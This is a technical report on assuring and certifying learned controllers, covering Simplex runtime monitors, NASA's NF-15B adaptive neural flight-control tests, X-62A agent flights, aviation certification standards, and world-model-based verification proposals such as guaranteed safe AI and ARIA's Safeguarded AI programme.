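| Real robot, circular paths | 11.44 | 2.31 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

The proof covers an idealised robot, and the margin that protected the real one came from testing. Looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs that used the proof's equations, but on the real robot it allowed errors of more than 11 metres. With ten steps, the real robot broke the limit 3 times in 129 interventions, each time while using two backups. With fifteen steps, there were no violations in 70 interventions. If those 70 interventions count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4% per intervention.

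The team then used a neural network trained to imitate a human operator as the main controller, with a look-ahead of twelve steps. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the backups intervened about once per run, for at most about a second. The monitor evidently interferes little with a reasonable controller, but the runs are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because the network might have stayed within the limit by itself.

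Engineers can also reduce unnecessary switches by calculating reachable sets while the plant runs. Xiang and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this in tens of milliseconds and lets the unverified controller operate over a larger region. Jäger and colleagues instead did the heavy computation in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each backup controller. The monitor then took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, with a control period of 50 milliseconds.

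### Plants with no safe fallback

Some plants have no fallback as simple as stopping a car. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a simulated drone that has to abandon its task when its vision fails. A planner that ignored this possibility let the drone reach a position over a busy road where it could only crash-land. The proposed planner changes the normal route so that the drone can always reach a safe fallback. This solves the problem for the drone, but the route is less direct, and the planner needs a model good enough to plan both the normal route and the fallback.

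An unstable plant is harder to protect because it needs active control at every moment. A backup for the X-59 would have to be a complete flight controller, and a proof about that controller would need a model of the unstable aircraft. Shutting down a tokamak also takes a carefully planned manoeuvre, and researchers at TCV used a learned model of the plasma for this.

### Sensor faults and false alarms

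A monitor can allow for small measurement errors. If the car's gap reading may be 2 metres too long and its speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the monitor must act at 44 metres instead of 40. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to plants whose state the sensors can measure only partly. But a margin of a few metres does not help if the sensor misses the obstacle entirely.

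*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a monitor on a real rover while a neural network drove it along a corridor. The monitor ran on the same computer as the network but in an isolated part of it, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side could not disable the monitor. It measured distances with a laser scanner because camera estimates were less reliable. However, the network used the same scanner, so a fault there would have given both of them wrong distances.

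The monitor had three zones around the rover. Obstacles in the outer two limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and an obstacle in the innermost zone triggered a stop. The team set the zone distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 0.1-second scanner cycle.

The team made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justified this by noting that the network can't command more than 1 m/s, so this part of the safety argument relied on the component they had declared untrustworthy. They then simulated one run with an attack that doubled the network's commands. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it and it reached the end of the corridor. A single run gives little assurance about the smaller side zones.

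Jäger and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangers when they tested a robot. Its monitor had to estimate how sharply the path bent. Estimates from a few points were noisy and triggered unnecessary switches, while estimates from many points could miss a sharp bend.

### Switching back and forth

Two controllers that each stabilize a plant can make it unstable when they alternate. Suppose the state has two parts, (x, y). Under the learned controller the next state is (2y, 0), and under the backup it is (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings any state to zero within two steps. If they alternate at every step, a state of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling. Running each controller for at least two steps at a time prevents this.

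A correct Simplex monitor would also stop the growth, because it would not return control if the learned controller's next command led outside the recoverable set. Frequent switching can still wear out actuators and make the plant perform badly. Nesti and colleagues therefore used two thresholds when they applied the design to a real inverted pendulum with a neural controller. Their index of the pendulum's state was 0 at the upright position and 1 at the boundary of the recoverable region. The backup took over at 1 and returned control only when the index had fallen below 0.1. After a hard push, the backup brought the pendulum back and the network resumed control.

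Blending commands, as on the F-16, avoids sudden changes, but a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a vehicle that follows the average drives straight into it.

### How small the plant model can become

For a plant with a simple fallback, the required model can be as small as a few numbers. The car's monitor needs the weakest braking, the greatest acceleration, the longest delay and the largest measurement error. The rover's monitor used stopping distances found by experiment, and the equations for the path-following robot had two state variables. Even for the F-16, eight equations were enough, although they treat the jet as a point mass and ignore wind.

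The model can be this small because it only has to cover the backup manoeuvre and the short time before the backup takes over. It doesn't have to predict what the learned controller will do over the next minute or how the plant would respond. Runtime assurance is therefore the most promising approach so far for a plant that is too complicated to model fully but easy to bring to a safe state.

The saving is much smaller for an unstable plant, because the backup then needs a verified controller, which requires a good plant model. For any plant, the remaining numbers must hold in the worst conditions, when they are often hardest to measure. The car's monitor, for example, can be relied on only on roads no slipperier than those on which the team measured the braking.

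## Flight tests and what certifiers accept

The numbers in a monitor are no longer valid if the plant changes, such as when an aircraft's control surface jams or part of its wing breaks off. NASA tested such changes in flight in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, where neural networks adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 while a pilot flew it. The project's reports are unusually useful because they describe what went wrong as well as what worked.

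The project was cautious in its first flights. According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, these tested a passive algorithm that estimated how the aircraft was responding, and a network that learned how these estimates differed from the expected values. In early 2006 the project began testing a second design, in which the networks' output changed the commands to the control surfaces.

### How a failure makes the plant model wrong

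Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a controller with a simplified plant model inside it:

x' = Ax + Bu.

Here x contains quantities such as pitch rate and angle of attack, and u contains the positions of the control surfaces. A describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and B how it responds to the surfaces. When the pilot asks for an acceleration x'c, the controller works backwards to the commands that should produce it:

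u = B⁻¹(x'c − Ax).

If A and B were exact, the aircraft would do what the pilot asked. The project simulated two failures that made them wrong. In one, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. This changed B, so a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching force, along with a strong roll. In flight, moving the stick forward or back caused more roll than pitch.

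The other failure changed A. The computer kept the aircraft stable by moving its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, in response to the angle of attack. Changing the strength of this response made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* mentions a real accident of this type in 1984, when an aircraft crashed after its wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel.

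### How the network adapted the control law

Ordinary feedback corrected small errors in the model. To correct larger errors, the project added three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and summed the results. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch command, the pitch error, the roll command and the angle of attack.

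For a single weight W with input B, the learning rule was essentially

W' = −G(eB + L|e|W),

where e is a measure of the error between the desired and actual response. G sets how fast the weight changes, and L pulls the weight back towards zero so that it doesn't grow without limit. The software updated the weights 80 times a second. It ignored errors inside a dead zone, which the engineers set 20% wider than the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres without a failure. They also capped the weights.

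Suppose a jammed stabilator halves the pitch response, and the network can add at most half the original command. If the pilot asks for 10 degrees per second squared, the aircraft first delivers 5. With the network's full correction it delivers 7.5, and ordinary feedback has to supply the rest. In flight, the weight on the pitch command reached its cap, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher cap might have improved the response.

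The controller kept its old A and B matrices, and the networks learned to offset the resulting errors. The method didn't diagnose the failure or build a new plant model, so engineers who want to predict what the adapted controller will do still need a model of the failed aircraft.

### What the team checked before flight

The team generated the networks' code automatically from block diagrams and checked it in stages, much as the Cessna team did. Larson, Burken and colleagues note in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the flight processor's outputs could never match the originals exactly, because the aircraft's data bus rounded 64-bit numbers to 16 bits.

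Formal testing took place in a simulator with a cockpit and the real network computer. The team wrote a procedure for each requirement, and both a test conductor and a witness judged whether the software had passed. The team corrected some faults by changing settings and left minor ones in place. In one piloted simulation with no failure, several yaw weights kept growing throughout the test, but they stayed small, and switching the network off caused only a slight yaw.

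Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees limits on the tracking error and the weights. However, in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson (2009) report that the project tried to use Lyapunov methods for verification and that the attempt "was not conclusive". Both statements can be true, because such a proof shows that the errors have a limit but doesn't allow engineers to calculate it, as Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in the 2005 NASA report *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. An error can stay within that limit and still be large enough to break an aircraft.

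### Limits on the network's commands

The project based its safety case on limiting what the networks could do. They ran on a single computer, so the engineers assumed the computer could send an extreme command at any moment. The conventional controller ran on four redundant channels and could take over. The pilots required that switching to the conventional controller cause no more than 0.5 g of sideways and 2 g of vertical acceleration beyond steady flight, and the team limited structural loads to 80% of what the airframe was designed to carry.

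The first safeguard switched the networks off when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In simulation, an extreme pitch command triggered the shutoff at 6 g, too late to prevent the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. An extreme roll command never triggered the shutoff, because the sideways acceleration stayed within its limit.

The team therefore added a floating limiter, which placed a moving window around each network's command. Inside the window the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed, but the window moved slowly. A command that kept going in one direction reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the network from learning. If the limiting lasted more than a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. With the limiter, the simulated pitch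 fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

The team checked the loads by repeating each simulated manoeuvre with an extreme command inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case the aircraft reached 11 g without the limiter, and the load on the forward fuselage was more than double the design limit. With the limiter it reached 2.5 g. The team didn't fly a test condition if its simulated loads exceeded 80% of the limit, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave lower loads.

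Burken and Larson report that the limiter tripped 14 times. They don't say how often the networks were engaged or how many trips prevented real danger, so the number doesn't give a failure rate.

This protection also depended on knowing the failure in advance, because the team set the speed of the window separately for each type and size of simulated failure. After real damage, nobody would know the right setting, and the conventional controller would have to fly the aircraft with a control law designed for an intact one.

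### Flying with a jammed stabilator

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). A rating of 1 to 3 counts as satisfactory. With no failure, both pilots gave a 2 for fine tracking, which means holding an exact position. Their ratings for the same task with the left stabilator frozen were:

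| Stabilator position | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal setting | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| At its normal setting | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees below | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees below | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees below | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees below | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The project had been challenged to demonstrate that it could improve flying qualities by one full level, such as from acceptable to satisfactory. The ratings did not consistently improve, and pilot B's were worse in roll for all three failures.

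Pilot A's two ratings with the networks off show why such comparisons are difficult. He learned to fly the failed aircraft between the two flights, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. If the team had used only his first flight as the baseline, the networks would have appeared to help much more than they did.

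The two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's response and keep the aircraft swinging. To find the cause, the researchers put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft. One weight, which fed the roll command into the pitch axis, had grown to 0.33. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal again but increased the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. Changing one of the roll network's weights from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

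The roll network never made that change because the errors stayed inside its dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond, but might also make it react to errors that don't matter.

The networks did help in some flights. Pilot A said that the aircraft felt less sluggish with them when the stabilator was 2 degrees below normal, which was consistent with the measurements. The aircraft's natural pitching frequency rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll near that frequency fell by 30%.

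The same failure led to different weights for different pilots, so each pilot flew a slightly different controller. A successful test with one pilot therefore couldn't show that the aircraft was safe for another. The researchers could trace the oscillation to particular weights because the networks were tiny and the linear model mostly matched the flight data. Tracing it would be much harder in a network with thousands of neurons.

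### Flying with reduced stability

The networks did better when the canards destabilised the aircraft. Bosworth measured stability margins in flight under increasingly severe failures. The gain margins in the table are for decreases in loop gain.

| Canard multiplier | Margins with networks off | Margins with networks on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB, 47° | 6.3 dB, 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB, 41° | 6.5 dB, 47° |
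| −1.25 | 2.5 dB, 28° | 4.6 dB, 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB, 17° | 5.0 dB, 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB, 12° | Not yet flown |

At −1.5, the aircraft would have become unstable after an 18% loss in loop strength without the networks, and after a 44% loss with them. The networks brought it close to the usual requirement of 6 decibels and 45 degrees, which it would otherwise have missed by a wide margin.

But these margins describe only one moment in the learning process. To calculate them, Bosworth held the weights at their average values during a frequency sweep, a test in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. When the pilot repeated the sweep at −1.5, the weights continued to change, and one reached its cap.

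The aircraft then followed the desired response more closely, but the stronger control loop had less margin at high frequencies and could eventually have caused structural vibrations. The learning rule reduced tracking errors without measuring the stability margin, so it could keep eroding the margin until oscillations appeared. Normal flying doesn't include such rapid stick movements, but Bosworth warns that gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

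### Estimating the network's confidence

Engineers wanted a way to tell during flight whether a network had finished adapting. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe a tool that uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely different network weights are, given the data so far, and converts this into an uncertainty range around the network's output.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, estimated at 0.5 ± 0.1. With an input of 4, its output is 2 ± 0.4. If recent data no longer fit that weight because of a failure, the estimate might widen to 0.5 ± 0.5, and the output to 2 ± 2. More data can narrow the range again around a new value.

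Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in the F-15 simulator, at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The range was narrow at first and widened sharply after a canard failure. The pilot kept moving the stick, which gave the network data to learn from, and the range narrowed as the network adapted.

Engineers could use the tool to decide when to stop or restart learning. But a narrow range shows only that the data leave little uncertainty about the network's output, not that the aircraft is stable or pleasant to fly. Jacklin and colleagues add that the tool can't distinguish the best set of weights from one that is merely better than similar sets. Steady weights can also be bad. In pilot B's flights, the roll weights hardly changed while the aircraft was oscillating.

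In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested a detector for the project's earlier learning network. It flagged any data outside a boundary drawn around 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight. The detector responded to both a jammed stabilator and the loss of half an aileron, and more strongly to the aileron damage. Liu and colleagues proposed using such detectors to keep unreliable data out of the network. But a filter that blocked all unfamiliar data would also block the data the network needs to adapt to damage, so they also monitored whether the network's learning was settling down.

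### The gaps that NASA identified

NASA's engineers had recognised many of these problems before the 2006 flights. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, listed checks for networks that are trained beforehand and then frozen. These included examining the training data, testing how sensitive the outputs are to small input changes, looking for jumps between the wind-tunnel data points, and confirming that loading the weights into the aircraft doesn't change them. Mackall and colleagues said that their report didn't fully cover networks that learn in flight, which were still being researched.

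Three years later, Jacklin and colleagues described what such a network would have to demonstrate:

- **Convergence.** The learning should settle on good weights wherever it starts. Pilots may restart it at any point in a flight, so engineers can't rely on one known starting state. Good control can also interfere with learning. If the aircraft is flying steadily, the inputs hardly vary and the algorithm may start fitting sensor noise.
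- **Speed.** A damaged aircraft may give the network only a few seconds. No general method could guarantee that learning would finish in time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the plant.
- **Stability.** Faster learning is more likely to make the weights oscillate. The standard methods for calculating margins require engineers to freeze the weights, which removes the behaviour they need to check.

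Jacklin and colleagues concluded that certification would probably take a combination of analysis, tools and simulation, but that nobody knew how much confidence the combination would justify. They also advised against using learning where a simpler method would do. Many aircraft, including the X-59, use gain scheduling, which selects pre-calculated controller settings for each flight condition. It works well for conditions the engineers anticipated, but not for unexpected damage.

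### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

More recent flights used agents with much more control over the aircraft. The US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew them on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the barrier-function filter. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the agents had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period.

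In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could take over from the agent, but DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights. It didn't announce who won. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it.

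The flights show that agents trained largely in simulation can control a real fighter through hard manoeuvres, at least under supervision. The flights are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all 21 had needed no intervention, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate would be about 13% per flight. That calculation also assumes the software stayed the same, but it changed repeatedly.

### What DO-178C asks for

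Civil aircraft must meet a different standard from supervised experiments. In the United States and Europe, developers usually show that airborne software is acceptable by following DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. It assigns the software a level from A to E according to how much harm a failure could do. At the strictest levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and show that the tests exercised the structure of the code.

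These rules fit hand-written programs, in which different lines handle different situations. A neural network runs nearly the same few lines for every input, and its behaviour depends on the weights. For the two-neuron controller u = −0.5x, the inputs 1 and −1 are enough to run every line and both sides of every ReLU. They would give the same coverage if training had produced a gain of −5, so full coverage provides little evidence that the weights are right.

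Tracing the weights to requirements is also difficult. In the F-15, engineers could say that a particular weight fed roll commands into pitch, but no requirement specified its value of 0.33. In a larger network, a single weight usually has no such meaning.

Learning in flight adds another problem. Jacklin and colleagues explain that DO-178B required software to behave in service as it did during verification and gave no explicit guidance on adaptive systems. They note one correct reply, that learning software is still deterministic because it behaves identically given the same inputs and starting state. But no two flights have identical inputs, and the F-15's weights differed even between pilots flying the same task.

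DO-178C also leaves the validation of the requirements to the aircraft's safety assessment, which for a controller brings back the plant model.

### Guidance for machine learning

By the end of 2025, neither the European nor the US regulator had adopted complete certification rules for machine learning. EASA, the European regulator, was closer to doing so. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covered systems that assist or cooperate with people and don't learn in service. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness for public comment.

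In its guidance, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. They then have to show that the training and test data represent these conditions, and that the system can detect when it has left them. For a controller, the domain might include altitude, speed, weather and sensor faults.

This requirement addresses the environment more directly than it does the plant. A list of conditions doesn't specify how the aircraft will respond to a command in each of them. Both F-15 pilots flew the same task with the same failures, but only one experienced the roll oscillation. Their flights would have been equivalent in a domain defined by altitude, speed and type of failure.

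The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It separates learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which continue to change. It recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so applicants can't use it as a certification standard.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on a more detailed process, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Drafts up to 2025 concentrated on models that developers train and freeze beforehand, so a controller that changes during flight, like the F-15's, falls outside their scope. The drafts use the operational design domain to connect the aircraft's requirements to the data and the model.

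ASTM's standard F3269, revised in 2021, covers runtime assurance designs like Simplex. Developers must justify the boundary at which the monitor acts and show that the backup works from there. Both tasks require facts about the plant, such as how far the F-15 continues to pitch up after its network is switched off.

### What a flight campaign can establish

Flight tests are the only tests in this report that use the complete aircraft, with its real delays, vibrations, sensors and pilots. They can expose errors in a plant model or provide evidence that it is accurate. For example, Larson and colleagues fed a pilot's recorded inputs into the simulator and found that it closely reproduced the aircraft's motion after a stabilator failure. Such a match justifies more trust in simulations of similar failures at similar speeds and altitudes.

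The F-15 networks could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95. The engineers chose the failures, modelled them beforehand and introduced them one at a time. A real collision or explosion might damage several surfaces and sensors at once, close to the ground. More hours of the same tests would make the estimated failure rate more precise for the conditions flown, but they wouldn't show how the aircraft responds with a different part missing.

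## World models for verifying more general AI systems

The F-15 team could choose the failures and model each one before the flight. Nobody can do that for everything a general-purpose AI system might affect, because its plant can include people, other software and institutions. If an AI system plans deliveries of medicine, for example, pharmacists may start hoarding stock once they notice that it cuts deliveries in quiet weeks. Researchers who work on such systems usually call everything outside the system its environment, and a mathematical description of the environment a world model, which has the same role in a proof as a plant model.

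### Environments that nobody can fully list

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ to check. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a run that violates Φ. The first of the paper's five challenges for verifying AI is producing the environment model.

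E is manageable for a device driver, the program that lets a computer use a disk or a printer. The driver and its environment interact through a well-defined interface. An engineer who doesn't know when signals will arrive can write E to allow them in any order, and a driver that works for every order will work for the real one.

This approach fails for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone every way they could change. If the engineer allows the other vehicles to do anything, the verifier will always find a crash, since a car in the next lane could swerve across too late for the self-driving car to brake. Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these spurious failures that the results would be useless in practice.

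Probabilities can distinguish likely behaviour from behaviour that is merely possible, and a range can replace a single probability when the data don't determine one. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard between one and three times in 1,000 minutes, and the car fails to stop in at most one in 1,000 of those cases. The chance of a collision is then at most 3 in a million per minute. This bound depends on a claim about how people drive, which is harder to establish than a claim about brakes.

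One way to model drivers is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. Its accuracy depends on the data and on the features the designer supplies. If no feature represents how hurried a driver is, the model may average hurried and relaxed drivers and predict neither well. Seshia and colleagues report that experiments with people in driving simulators have produced models useful for verification and control. However, people may take risks in a simulator that they wouldn't take on a road.

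### Assumptions that the system monitors

Seshia and colleagues propose introspective environment modelling, which starts from the system instead of the environment. It aims to find assumptions A about the environment that are sufficient for Φ, and to have the system check them while it runs. Anything that A doesn't cover can then vary freely.

In an automatic emergency braking system, a camera films the road, a neural network detects objects in the images, and a controller applies the brakes. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image made of 1.8 million numbers (1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours). But Φ can require the moving car to keep a minimum distance from any object, without mentioning the network or pedestrians.

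Suppose the car travels at v, brakes at b, and needs τ seconds to recognise an object and start braking. To stop 2 metres short of a stationary object, it must have the object in view from a distance of at least

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + 2.

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, this is 52 metres. For objects ahead, A therefore consists of four assumptions: they are stationary, they come into view at least 52 metres away, the network recognises them within half a second, and the road allows braking at 5 m/s². As long as these assumptions hold, the objects' colour and the number of people on the pavement no longer matter.

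The car can monitor some of these assumptions. If it detects that fog has cut visibility to 32 metres, the formula gives a safe speed of 15 m/s. If the fog begins abruptly, though, the car enters it at 20 m/s and has no guarantee until it has slowed down. It is harder to monitor whether the network has recognised everything, because the camera system can't report a pedestrian that it missed. A separate radar might detect the pedestrian, but relying on it would also make the car brake for objects that don't matter.

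Ideally, A would be the weakest assumption that is sufficient for Φ, since a stronger one fails more often and each failure interrupts the car. A also has to be easy to monitor and, if there is a human driver, easy to explain. These aims can conflict. For example, a weak assumption might be that no child behind a parked van is about to run into the road, but no sensor can check that. The car could instead check that no parked vans are close to its lane, but it would then have to drive very slowly on most city streets.

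Seshia and colleagues say that extracting such assumptions has worked in simple cases but needs more research to become practical. ModelPlex also derives runtime checks, but from a complete model written by an engineer, whereas introspective modelling is meant to find out how little of a model is enough. Some modelling is still necessary, since the calculation above used a formula for stopping distance. Because that calculation only considered objects ahead, it put no condition on the car behind, which could break Φ by following too closely when the brakes come on.

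### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI for systems with much broader abilities and for AI in safety-critical uses. It has the same structure. A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI system affects the world. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

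The proposal grades world models by how much reason people have to trust them. At the lowest level there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that people can run but can't read. The level after that is a learned model that people test by checking whether it assigns enough probability to established scientific models. Higher levels require either an audit of the whole model by human experts or a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. On this scale, the network that predicted tearing in the DIII-D tokamak is a trained simulator, while experts could audit the eight linear equations for ACAS Xu in an afternoon.

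Under the proposal, the model needs only the scope and detail that the specification and the system's use require, rather than the whole world. A model for an insulin pump has to cover blood sugar, meals and exercise, but not the weather. Where knowledge is poor, the model can be probabilistic, or conservative enough to include more behaviour than is really possible.

Verifying conservatively means rejecting some plans that we could accept if we knew how likely each scenario was. Suppose an AI system plans how to balance a power grid, and the chance of a blackout must be at most 1 in 1,000. Under the plan, the chance is 1 in 10,000 if demand follows forecast A and 1 in 500 if it follows forecast B. Someone who considers A 90% likely calculates an overall chance of 2.9 in 10,000 and accepts the plan. Someone who has no basis for assigning probabilities to the forecasts, a situation economists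 call Knightian uncertainty, must use the worse forecast and reject the plan.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme in this area, calls for a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty. It also suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This makes sense for the grid because a blackout might happen even if nothing is done.

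Her examples of certificates include supermartingales, which extend barrier certificates to systems with random behaviour. For safety alone, the idea is to find a function V of the state that

- is never negative,
- is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and
- does not increase on average from one step to the next.

Let p be the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state, and suppose each run stops if it does. Runs that reach an unsafe state end with V at 1 or more, so the average of V over all runs is at least p. But the average can't exceed V's starting value, so p ≤ V(start). If V starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 1,000.

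V can be a neural network. Finding one is hard but checking it is much easier, so an untrusted AI system can search for V and a small trusted program can check it. However, the average in the condition on V is calculated from the world model's probabilities. If dangerous events are more common in reality than in the model, V may actually increase on average, in which case the bound no longer holds.

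### Objections to world models, and the replies

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that we have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee. In one of his examples, proving whether a DNA sequence could harm people might require simulating years of life in whole human bodies, each with an estimated 36 trillion cells.

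Defenders of formal methods answered that they had proposed checking narrower questions than this, and that where nobody can tell what is safe, one should be extremely conservative. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and engineers could prove that it obeys the list using only a model of the machine. This is a good reply where such a crude restriction is acceptable. But the proof would not show that the listed sequences are harmless, and the machine would be little use for research into new sequences.

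In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework does not solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong.

Moving the problem can be worthwhile. For the car-following network, measuring the brakes could settle several of the remaining questions. It is less useful when the remaining questions are about people, because people change their behaviour in response to the system. If drivers learn that cars with automatic brakes always give way, they may cut in front of them more often. The cars would then have made a previously accurate model wrong, and no measurement taken before they went on sale could have shown this.

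Open computer networks have a similar problem. An AI agent with internet access can reach vast numbers of machines running software that nobody has catalogued, and attackers operate some of these machines. A gust of wind is equally likely whether or not an engineer has modeled it, but attackers look for whatever the model leaves out. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to how often an omission will matter.

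A large world model also needs constant maintenance. If it describes 500 software components and each changes once a year, about 1.4 components will change per day, and any of these changes could invalidate the proof. Ammann's plan includes incremental checking, so the tools don't have to recheck everything when facts are added. Someone must still check whether the model correctly describes each new version, which may take longer than updating the proof.

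Advocates also expect AI systems to do much of the modelling and proving, citing how good they have become at mathematics. The evidence is better for some parts of this work than for others. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The new version could be checked against the original program, but a model of how pharmacists respond to shortages can be checked only against what pharmacists actually do.

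She acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Some advocates go further and call a good framework for world models the hard part of the approach. The two sides therefore agree on where the difficulty lies and disagree mainly about whether narrow models and AI labour can reduce it enough.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built

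The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, who helped write the 2024 proposal, was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a world model and a specification.

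The programme had three strands: modelling and proof tools, machine learning, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications. One of them, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains, a controlled process that includes factories, lorries, regulators and buyers. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, SAILS has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. These are the first steps towards a world model, but a guarantee about a working supply chain would be a much larger result.

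ARIA has since changed direction twice. It cancelled the machine-learning strand, which was to receive £18 million, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop.

ARIA then dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems and moved the strand to cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped the programme would offer a safer way of using AI than general chat access, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It says progress in AI has falsified this hypothesis. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society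 more resilient.

The change postpones the work that would have tested the critics' objections most directly. It doesn't show that the critics were right, because none of the reasons for it is that the teams tried to model the world and failed.

Cybersecurity is a much easier place to start. As Russell and colleagues pointed out, the "plant" of a program is mostly a computer that executes known instructions. The approach also has a strong practical result in this area. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by a team of testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This result concerns the helicopter's resistance to hacking and doesn't establish anything about how it flies. Ammann says HACMS showed that such security was possible in principle, but that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with the size of the software.

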